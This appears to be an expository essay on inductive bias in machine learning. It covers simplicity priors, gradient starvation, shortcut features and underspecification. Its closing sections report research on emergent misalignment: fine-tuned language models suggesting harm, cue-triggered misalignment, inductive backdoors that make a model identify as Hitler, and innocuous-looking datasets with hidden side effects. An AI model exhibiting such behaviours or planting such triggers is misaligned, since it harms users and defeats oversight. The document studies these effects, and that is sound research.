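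The weights also depend on the programming language. Any universal language can run programs written in another if we put an interpreter in front of them, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for a given sequence by at most a constant. That constant can be any size, and an interpreter of 1,000 bits can change a program's weight by a factor of 2^1000, although advocates of the method take the bound to show that the choice of language matters little. For any fixed set of data, some language makes the "grue" rule short and the "green" rule long. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any preference can be described as a preference for "simplicity", since a suitable code can give any set of favourite hypotheses the shortest descriptions.

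Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff induction gives no independent support to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, although many people have hoped it would justify the razor. If the data come from a computable source, the mixture's predictions will almost certainly approach the right probabilities, but this is because the mixture gives every such source some positive weight. Weights that favoured long programs over many shorter ones would give the same result, provided that every program had some weight.

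The regret bound is better for programs with larger weights, as a defender could point out. But infinitely many positive weights can add up to at most 1 only if nearly all of them are tiny, so any list of weights has to favour some programs over most others. The mathematics doesn't show that the favoured programs should be the short ones.

Some researchers nevertheless treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it if we choose the language and the limits on computation accordingly. The advice then excludes no computable predictor unless someone can say which approximations are better, and that requires arguing for a particular bias.

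### Simplicity relative to what we already know

Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the problem of language by giving up absolute simplicity. They prefer predictors that are *accessible*, meaning that a short program can produce them using all the information the learner already has. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a short download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to produce it.

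They represent this existing information by a string q, which every program may consult. If q is a copy of the internet, a short program can download a programming language, a few datasets and a trained model and combine them. A program's weight still depends on its length, but length now measures only what someone would have to add to q.

Their main theorem limits this mixture's regret against any rival predictor to the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and q lacks, plus a constant that depends on the computer. A second theorem shows that no small program can create such information. So a rival can do much better only if somebody has in effect put some of the answers into it. In the modulo-19 example, it is easy to write a learner that settles on the identity after seeing f(4) = 4. But the code of a learner that settled on f₂ that early would have to contain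 information equivalent to the other two observations.

This is a good answer to part of the language problem. If a more suitable language exists and we have access to it, q already includes it, and we can use it with little penalty. But the answer makes the choice of bias depend on the learner's history, so it is open to the same objection as Goodman's entrenchment. A community that had always used "grue" would have a different q, and the same theorem would support it. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that the mixture may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would be much better.

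The new mixture is also incomputable, so it does not affect Putnam's argument. The paper acknowledges that any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than a rival that makes the opposite predictions in about the same computing time. It presents the mixture as the ideal for a learner with unlimited computation.

The reply also doesn't restore independent support for Occam's razor. It replaces the claim that short hypotheses are more likely to be true with the more modest point that we can't use a predictor we have no means of finding. That is a sensible reason not to worry about clairvoyant rivals, but it gives us no evidence that the predictors we can find are right about the next case.

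### Betting on methods with a good record

The idea of competing only with accessible methods comes from Gerhard Schurz, who defends *meta-induction* in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). A meta-inductive predictor tracks the success of other prediction methods and relies more on those that have done well. Meta-induction needs only a limited number of methods, so a program with access to their predictions can carry it out.

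The mixture argument shows why this can work without any assumption about the world. If there are 1,000 methods and each starts with weight 1/1,000, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Over 10,000 predictions, this is about a thousandth of a bit per prediction. So if one of the methods predicts well, the mixture will too, regardless of how that method makes its predictions.

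Wolpert accepts that such guarantees are real "free lunches" but denies that they solve Hume's problem. They concern how the errors of different methods are related, not how well any method does on its own. Averaged over all targets, the meta-inductive predictor is right about the next bit half the time, like every other method. One method can do far better than another on a few targets and slightly worse on a great many, so it can have a much smaller maximum regret without a better average. Wolpert adds that if we make decisions under uncertainty in the usual way, by comparing expected results, a smaller maximum regret is no reason to prefer a method. He also doubts that the guarantees describe science, because researchers compare only a few theories at a time and don't revise their choice after every observation.

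He is right about what the guarantees cover. If all 1,000 methods are coin tosses, meta-induction will match the best coin toss. But low regret can still be useful to someone who refuses to put a probability on every possible world. She can't compare methods by their average performance across worlds, and she can reasonably want a method that can't fall far behind the others available to her.

Schurz also proposes a prior under which past bits are informative. He gives equal probability to each possible frequency of 1s instead of to each pattern. For two bits, no 1s, one 1 and two 1s each have probability 1/3, with the middle case split evenly between 01 and 10. After a first 1, the probability of a second is 2/3, whereas it would be 1/2 if all four patterns were equally likely.

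Wolpert objects that statistical physics relies on equal probabilities for patterns, such as the arrangements of the tiny magnets in a piece of iron, and that thousands of experiments support this assumption. Those experiments are good evidence about magnets, but they don't show that experimental results in general are uniform over patterns. If they were, we could learn nothing about the next experiment from the thousands already done. A prior that works for the arrangement of magnets can work very badly for the success of physical theories.

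### Biases that suit particular data

A bias may likewise work for neural networks because it suits the kinds of data people usually give them. Batterman and Woodward (2025) defend this view for images in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They deny that any ranking of hypotheses is right for every kind of data, and think a preference for simplicity helps only when it reflects facts about the subject.

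In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek analysed photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. Neighbouring pixels on the same object usually have similar brightness, while brightness can jump at an object's edge. This mixture of smooth areas and sharp edges looks statistically the same at different scales. When Ruderman and Bialek averaged the pixels in blocks, up to 32 × 32, the distribution of contrast kept its shape. The amount of variation at spatial frequency k was proportional to 1/k^(2−η), with η = 0.19. Reducing every pixel to black or white changed η only to 0.20. Other researchers found similar scaling in photographs from quite different places.

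Gradient descent tends to find functions with a low *norm*, which roughly means that their coefficients are small and their outputs don't change sharply. Batterman and Woodward conjecture that networks do well on images because this tendency matches the smoothness of images. They cite two findings as support. Networks can memorise images with randomly assigned labels but then fail on new images, even though the preference for low-norm functions is the same as with real labels. Networks also did less well than methods based on decision trees in 2022 comparisons using tables of data, where neighbouring columns, such as age and postcode, need not have similar values.

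The comparisons show that a fixed bias can succeed on some data and fail on other data, but they are weaker evidence that smoothness is the reason. An image is smooth if its brightness changes slowly from one position to the next, whereas a classifier is smooth if its output changes slowly as the brightness of the pixels changes. These are different properties, and the match between them needs more explanation than Batterman and Woodward give. A learner whose bias had nothing to do with smoothness would also fail on random labels.

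Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue the opposite in a 2024 position paper. Ebtekar and colleagues quote their claim that "low-complexity structure shared by real-world datasets and machine learning models" allows one class of models to generalise across many domains. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of that position paper, argued in 2025 for combining a very flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple solutions, so that the data can override the preference when necessary.

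An experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025) gives this view some support. They set a network's weights at random and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they measured with a standard compression algorithm. The way they chose the random weights made little difference. So these networks were biased towards simple functions before any training. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but warns against treating it as an approximation to a universal bias. The experiment shows a bias towards functions that one kind of compression makes short, and it is not yet known which data that bias suits.

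The history of computer vision also gives some support to general biases. Ebtekar and colleagues recall that convolutional networks overtook programs built on hand-designed image features, and then largely gave way to methods with even less built-in structure. But this doesn't show that specific knowledge is useless, because a flexible learner may acquire it from a larger dataset.

The regret bound gives a rough idea of how much more loss a general learner may incur than a specialist. Suppose a specialist's bias gives the right rule a weight of 2^(−10), while a general preference for short programs gives it 2^(−1000). The general learner may eventually predict just as well, but the bound allows it up to 990 more bits of loss before then. That may be trivial for a company with billions of images but disastrous for a hospital with 200 patients. Letting the general learner consult existing medical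 knowledge, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose, would reduce the extra loss, but the learner's success would then depend on the same specific knowledge that the specialist used.

Goldblum's view is therefore closer to Batterman and Woodward's than it first appears. Both rely on a match between the learner and the world, but they differ over how much of the world one preference can match. Ebtekar and colleagues ask of Goldblum's claim, "low complexity relative to what, and why". They also object that its support comes from past success, which their own result about sequences of problems shows cannot be the ultimate justification. The same objection applies to the measurements of photographs, although these have the practical advantage that someone can repeat them on a new collection of images before trusting a network with it.

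Such a check still wouldn't settle which parts of an image a network should use. Animals and their surroundings both consist of smooth areas bounded by edges, so if all the cats in the training photos are indoors and all the dogs are on grass, a preference that suits natural images can suit a rule about the grass as well as a rule about the dog.

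## How neural networks come to rely on some features and not others

When all the dogs in the training photos stand on grass, whether a network relies on the grass or the dog depends largely on which it learns to detect first.

### An easy feature and a harder one

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to reduce the *loss*, a smooth measure of training error. It changes a weight quickly if the weight strongly affects the outputs and changing it helps with many cases the network still gets wrong. The network therefore learns easy features first. Once those features account for most cases, little error remains, so the other weights don't change much.

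We can show this numerically with logistic regression, a very simple classifier. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The easy feature, the background, is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of the training photos. The harder feature, the animal's shape, is faint, with a value of only +0.1 or −0.1, but its sign matches the label in every training photo. The model computes a score s, the weighted sum of the two features, and assigns "dog" the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Its error on a photo is 1 minus the probability it assigns to the correct label. At each training step, every weight changes by the average, over all photos, of error × y × feature value.

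Let a be the amount that the background adds to the score when it points to the right label, and b the amount that the shape adds. The score in favour of the right label is a + b on the 95% of photos where the two agree, and b − a on the 5% that are counterexamples to the background rule. One step changes the two amounts by

Δa = 0.95 σ(−a − b) − 0.05 σ(a − b)

Δb = 0.01 × [0.95 σ(−a − b) + 0.05 σ(a − b)].

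The factor of 0.01 is 0.1 squared, because the faint value 0.1 scales both how fast the weight changes and how much the weight affects the score. When a and b start at zero, the first step adds 0.45 to a and 0.005 to b.

| Step | Background, a | Shape, b | Average error | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | undecided |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.09 | wrong |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.08 | wrong |
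| 2,400 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.05 | about even |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.03 | right |

By step 100, the average error has fallen so much that the shape gains strength at less than a fifth of its initial speed. The model stays at 95% accuracy for about 2,400 steps, although a perfect rule is available throughout. If we remove the background from the data, b reaches 1.8 after about 690 steps.

The outcome is worse if the background matches the label in every training photo. There are then no terms for counterexamples, so a grows exactly 100 times as fast as b at every step. The shape never contributes more than about 1% of the score, so the model will label a dog in a living room as a cat no matter how long it trains.

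### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, *gradient starvation*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to features of different strengths and defines it formally. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger in the data reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens for two classes and two features when the features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, meaning that some training cases contain both. The proof covers very wide networks trained with *cross-entropy*, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

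A slight change in the training data can change which features a network relies on. In one small experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two curved groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and several other standard adjustments didn't restore the curve. Penalizing large outputs did restore it, because the penalty stops the horizontal coordinate from driving the error to zero on its own.

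Gradient starvation can also be useful when the strongest feature is as reliable in new cases as in the training data, because a network that doesn't use the weaker features is less likely to fit chance patterns in that data.

In the worked example, the model eventually comes to rely on the harder feature because of the counterexamples to the easier one. These produce 5% of the total error at the start but half of it by step 100, since the model is nearly right about everything else. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes the same explanation for neural networks. Once a shortcut has reduced the error as much as it can, the cases that fit it produce little error, so the few that contradict it have more influence on training, and in a sufficiently capable network this can overcome the preference for the easy feature.

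The amount of training data also affects which features a network relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and of the labels given that rule. Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the background rule. If 5% of photos break the background rule, listing those exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per photo in the whole set, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 3,500 photos. If no photo breaks the background rule, that rule gives the shorter total however many photos there are. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor, which always finds the shortest total description.

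### Simplicity bias in training

A large network can also deal with exceptions by memorising them. Experiments by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made this a central worry. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. A "linear" feature has low values for one class and high values for the other, so its boundary needs one straight piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four.

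When one linear feature and many 5-slab features all predicted the label perfectly, networks of several designs used only the linear one. Shuffling the linear feature's values among the test cases reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect, even with 249 of them. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear feature was missing.

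The result held when the simple feature was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear feature was uninformative in 10% of cases, so it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab feature could give 100%. Six networks still ignored the slabs, scoring between 94.0% and 94.9% on test cases. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, so they had apparently memorised many of the uninformative cases, which removed the error that would have pushed them towards a better rule. *When Data Imbalance Helps* reports that You and colleagues (2025) traced such memorisation to a small subset of neurons.

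Each picture in a third dataset had a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small photo from CIFAR-10, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pictures perfectly from the digit, and shuffling the photos did not change their accuracy. With only the photos to use, one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy.

It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary data, because the researchers designed the features to be separate and very unequal. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used such artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and rigorously establish the simplicity bias for networks with a single hidden layer. For larger networks and natural images, the evidence is still experimental.

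### A prediction as a sum over training cases

The same bias appears in another form if we ask how much each training case contributes to a prediction. Write f(x) for the network's output on a new case x, and ∇f(x) for its gradient, the list of numbers saying how much f(x) would change with a small change in each weight. One small step of gradient descent moves the weights by ε Σᵢ eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where ε is the step size and eᵢ is the signed error on training case xᵢ. The output on x therefore changes by approximately

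ε Σᵢ eᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

K, called a *kernel*, measures how similar two cases are. They are similar if weight changes that raise the output on one also raise it on the other. Adding up the training steps gives a prediction that is a weighted sum over the training cases, as in a softer version of the nearest-neighbour method.

In the example with the faint shape, K is the product of the two backgrounds plus the product of the two shapes. Two photos with the same background and different animals have K = 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. Two photos of the same animal against different backgrounds have K = −0.99. A dog on grass and a cat on grass are therefore nearly identical under the kernel, so early in training each labelled dog on grass pushes the model towards calling the cat a dog. Here the encoding supplies the feature weights that the ugly duckling theorem showed must come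 from somewhere.

For this linear model, the sum is exact for any step size, because the gradient does not depend on the current weights. In a neural network, the gradient does depend on them, so K changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this change shrinks to zero as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, K depends only on the network's depth, the function its units apply and the spread of the random initial weights. Their proof covers training on squared error. The result fails for cross-entropy with ordinary labels, because a perfect fit requires infinitely large outputs and the weights keep moving. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, show that K stays nearly constant in wide networks trained with cross-entropy if a penalty keeps the weights near their initial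 values, or if the labels are softened so that every class has some probability. The theorem about gradient starvation assumes a constant kernel and includes a penalty of this kind, so the newer result makes that assumption more credible for wide networks.

A kernel that is fixed before training does not depend on the labels, so the network would use the same measure of similarity to sort photos by animal as by background. Only the weights on the training cases would differ. The network would still favour some patterns, because gradient descent first learns the parts of the target that the kernel represents most strongly, an effect known as *spectral bias*. But *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the absence of *feature learning* as a key limitation of this theory. *Lecture notes* (2026) uses that term for neurons becoming selective, during training, for patterns relevant to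 the task.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, drew a bolder conclusion for networks of any width. He added up K along the path the weights take during training to get a *path kernel*, and showed that the final prediction is a sum over training cases weighted by this kernel. The result is exact in the limit of infinitely small training steps and approximate otherwise. He argued that deep networks therefore only match new cases against stored ones, which casts doubt on the common view that they discover new ways of representing data.

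The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion, because the path kernel depends on the path, which depends on the labels, so the similarity itself is partly learned. Domingos also notes that the weights on the training cases depend on the new case, unlike in an ordinary kernel method. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found that the earlier formula, which assumes tiny steps, is noticeably inaccurate at practical step sizes. Their version is exact for a finite network trained with finite steps, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero. Computing the kernel still requires following the weights through the whole of training, so nobody can work it out in advance and use it to predict which features the network will use.

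*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that the two views are compatible. Infinitely wide networks that learn features are also kernel machines, with kernels that adapt to the task, and these kernels had lower test loss on standard benchmarks than fixed ones. An adaptive kernel can still rely on misleading features. If grass predicts "dog" in the training data, the kernel can put more weight on grass.

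### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence about which features image classifiers use comes from pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed 1,280 computer-generated pictures, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time.

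| Observer | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training data could explain much of this preference for texture, because texture is nearly enough to classify ImageNet. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of photos. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photos. The network trained on repainted pictures also recognised ordinary photos fairly well, with the right label in its top five for 82.6% of them, while the one trained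 on ordinary photos managed only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. Both networks had the same architecture, so the architecture did not force the preference for texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the result. They object that the borrowed texture also carried colour and bits of shape, and that it took up more of the picture because it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. They also argue that when cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the network could do well without that cue.

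Another way to test which features a network relies on is to weaken one kind at a time and measure how much accuracy the network keeps. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when researchers smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the photo into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also disrupts small parts such as an ear or a wheel, it kept 28%, while a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% and people kept 76%.

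This test also has weaknesses. The researchers found that a similar smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, so 80% may overstate how well the network does without texture. Shuffling also creates edges that no training photo contained, which may account for some of the loss. But the two experiments' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Both indicate that older networks relied heavily on small local patterns and much less on an object's overall outline, and that different training reduced this reliance. Burgert and colleagues also found that the preference varies by field, with medical models depending more on colour and models for satellite images more on texture.

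### Having a feature and using it

A network that labels the elephant-skinned cat an elephant may still contain information about the cat's shape. The Waterbirds dataset made it possible to study this difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2020, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photos, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and labeled each image by whether the species is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each kind have the matching background, so only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way was about 97% accurate on average, but only about 60% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

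In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson retrained only the last layer of a trained classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the quantities that the earlier layers produce. They used a small held-out set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 75% to about 93%. Their starting figure was higher than Sagawa's because they trained the original network differently. The earlier layers must therefore have already represented the bird well enough, and the original last layer had given too much weight to the background.

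The repair requires photos of birds against backgrounds that don't match their usual ones, and someone has to know that the background is the problem. The network had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so its ability to recognise birds may have come from there rather than from the biased photos. The experiment shows that a network can have a feature but make little use of it. It doesn't show that biased training always teaches the network that feature.

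*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the pictures of digits and vehicles generally do represent the vehicle, if we take the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of a network as its most important features. These pictures had seemed a clear case of a network never learning the harder feature. The two findings can both be right, because the earlier shuffling test measured what affects the output. To find out whether a better rule can be recovered from a network, we have to examine its internals as well as its answers.

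### Equal scores, different rules

If several rules fit the training data, chance can affect which one a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differ in other ways that matter. In one experiment, they trained 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training cases. The classifiers' accuracies were almost identical on ordinary test photos but varied much more on artificially degraded photos, such as pixelated ones. In another experiment, models that detect eye disease from photos of the retina did about equally well on photos from familiar cameras,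 but their performance differed on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data.

In the simplest case, a linear model is trained without weight decay on photos that all have a red pixel in the corner, and the pixel's weight stays at its random initial value. Models trained from different random seeds could therefore agree on every photo with a red corner pixel and disagree on one where that pixel is yellow.

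Underspecification can also affect reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which moves lead to reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent crosses a level full of obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

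"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor learning either rule over the other. "Reach the end" is plausibly easier, because the end of the level is always in the same direction, while an agent has to find the coin on the screen. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much rarer. This is consistent with the dogs and cats calculation, in which a few counterexamples eventually account for much of the remaining error.

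### When a bias towards simplicity helps

Despite these failures, networks might not do better without a preference for simple features. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested this in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, using CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that learn from images paired with captions. They made the networks' responses smoother or less smooth, and measured simplicity bias as sensitivity to gradual changes across an image divided by sensitivity to fine detail. In one network, the adjustment raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42.

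After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on images from a new distribution, including wildlife photos from automatic cameras. Models with a weaker bias better resisted *adversarial attacks*, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image to cause an error. But the stronger bias helped when the attacker had designed the changes for a different model.

Shah and colleagues blamed simplicity bias for poor performance on new distributions, but they measured something different, so their results need not contradict these. In their digit pictures, the simple feature was the one that a shift would make unreliable. In the wildlife photos, a smoother network ignores some fine detail, which may be what changes most from one camera to another. The bias helps if the simple features are the stable ones, and we can't tell whether they are by measuring simplicity alone.

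Simplicity bias can do harm even without a spurious feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group of cases than on another because that group is more complex for it to learn, even when the training data contain both groups equally and offer no obvious shortcut. Making the groups the same size would therefore not remove this difference.

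### Shortcuts in language models

Language models can use other kinds of features, such as the grammatical pattern of a sentence. If most training questions with a certain pattern are about geography, the pattern becomes a clue to the subject. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models rely on such links between syntax and subject area, and that their performance drops when a familiar pattern appears in another area. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because it could not confirm that their training data contained these links. It also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so the size of the problem in those models is an open question.

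*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes two related findings. De Leeuw and colleagues (2025) gave models arithmetic in unfamiliar symbols and found that they fell back on the meanings they had learned for those symbols. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models scored higher on public mathematics tests than on equivalent private ones, and that the gap was larger for models more likely to reproduce the public test's examples. The second result may reflect memorised questions more than a shortcut, although both raise a score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

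A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it relies on an overly simple feature or a spurious one. Shah and colleagues found that their networks stayed highly confident even when every complex feature contradicted the simple one, because the complex features had no effect on the output. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that spurious correlations cause the same problem for methods of detecting false statements by language models. These methods often look for low confidence or for answers that vary when the question is repeated, but a model that has firmly learned a wrong association will repeat it consistently.

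A model that improves with more training on a task may still rely on a shortcut. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* notes that Chen and colleagues (2026) greatly improved accuracy on causal questions by fine-tuning models on artificial examples, but did not investigate whether the models had learned to reason about causes or had found a shortcut in how the examples were generated. If the test questions were generated the same way, either would improve accuracy.

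## How fine-tuned language models carry lessons to new prompts

Fine-tuning often teaches a language model one narrow task, but users may then give the model any prompt. The training examples usually share many features. For instance, they may all be requests for Python code, with answers that contain a security flaw and don't mention it. A rule based on any of these features would fit the data, but the rules would apply to different sets of new prompts.

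### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a case in which the lesson spread much further than expected. The journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy.

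As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. When a user said she had "had enough" of her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman in one answer. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned.

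The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*, partly because it is stronger in more capable models.

The 20% figure overstates how often the model misbehaves in general, because the researchers chose the eight questions for their interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

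### The same code, requested for a reason

The most informative control kept the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

| What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary code | insecure code | about 20% |
| insecure code for a legitimate purpose | the same insecure code | almost none |
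| ordinary code | secure code | almost none |

The assistant's answers are identical in the first two rows, so the wording of the requests must explain the difference. Unrequested insecure code is an example of both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", while insecure code written for a security class is an example of only the first. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the code affects how far the lesson spreads. Another control supports this distinction, because models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly misaligned in the same way.

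The legitimate purpose might also work as a cue, so that the model learns the broad lesson but applies it only when similar words appear. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding phrases about preparing class materials and "legitimate purposes" to the eight questions. GPT-4.1 trained on the requested insecure code had a misalignment rate near zero on the plain questions and 7.1% on the altered ones. Training on secure code produced almost no misalignment on either set. The stated purpose therefore limited where GPT-4.1 applied the broad lesson but didn't fully prevent the model from learning it. GPT-4o's rate with the added phrases was only 0.3%, so the original explanation fits that model better.

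A fine-tuned model can apply a lesson to new kinds of requests, but only when the prompt shares some feature with the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the user in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The misaligned behavior had spread from recipes to general advice, but it still depended on the mention of fishing.

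### Old bird names

Late in 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues published a follow-up, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which the lesson had nothing to do with harm. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated bird names from John James Audubon's nineteenth-century book *The Birds of America*. The model then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

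The training data fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". The second rule is broader, but a model trained on many old books may already have learned most of what is needed to follow it. Another dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The biographical questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When that format appeared in a new prompt, the model could identify itself as Hitler and give misaligned answers.

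People are poor at predicting such effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. On a sample of 64 of these datasets, machine-learning researchers identified the side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86%, so the data contained clues that most of the researchers missed.

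### Why a broad rule might be easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice made a model misaligned on other subjects too. When they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on those subjects, it learned to give bad advice only about medicine. So a narrow solution existed, but ordinary training did not find it.

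For a weight change of a given size, the broad solution had a lower loss on the medical data than the other solution, and small random disturbances increased its loss less. Gradient descent would therefore tend to favour the broad solution, much as it favours simple features in image classifiers.

A toy calculation shows how a broad change to a model can be smaller than a narrow one. Suppose every request for advice activates a shared feature with strength 1, and medical requests also activate a medical feature with strength 0.5. Training must raise a "harmful advice" score by 1 on medical requests. If we change the two features' weights by a and b, we need a + 0.5b = 1. The smallest such change is a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, with a length of about 0.89. It also raises the score by 0.8 on every other request for advice. Changing only the medical feature's weight would require b = 2, which is more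 than twice as large.

Some evidence supports shared features of this kind. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work in which Soligo and colleagues found similar patterns of internal activity linked to misalignment in separately fine-tuned models. Betley and colleagues also cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature, which became stronger after training on insecure code.

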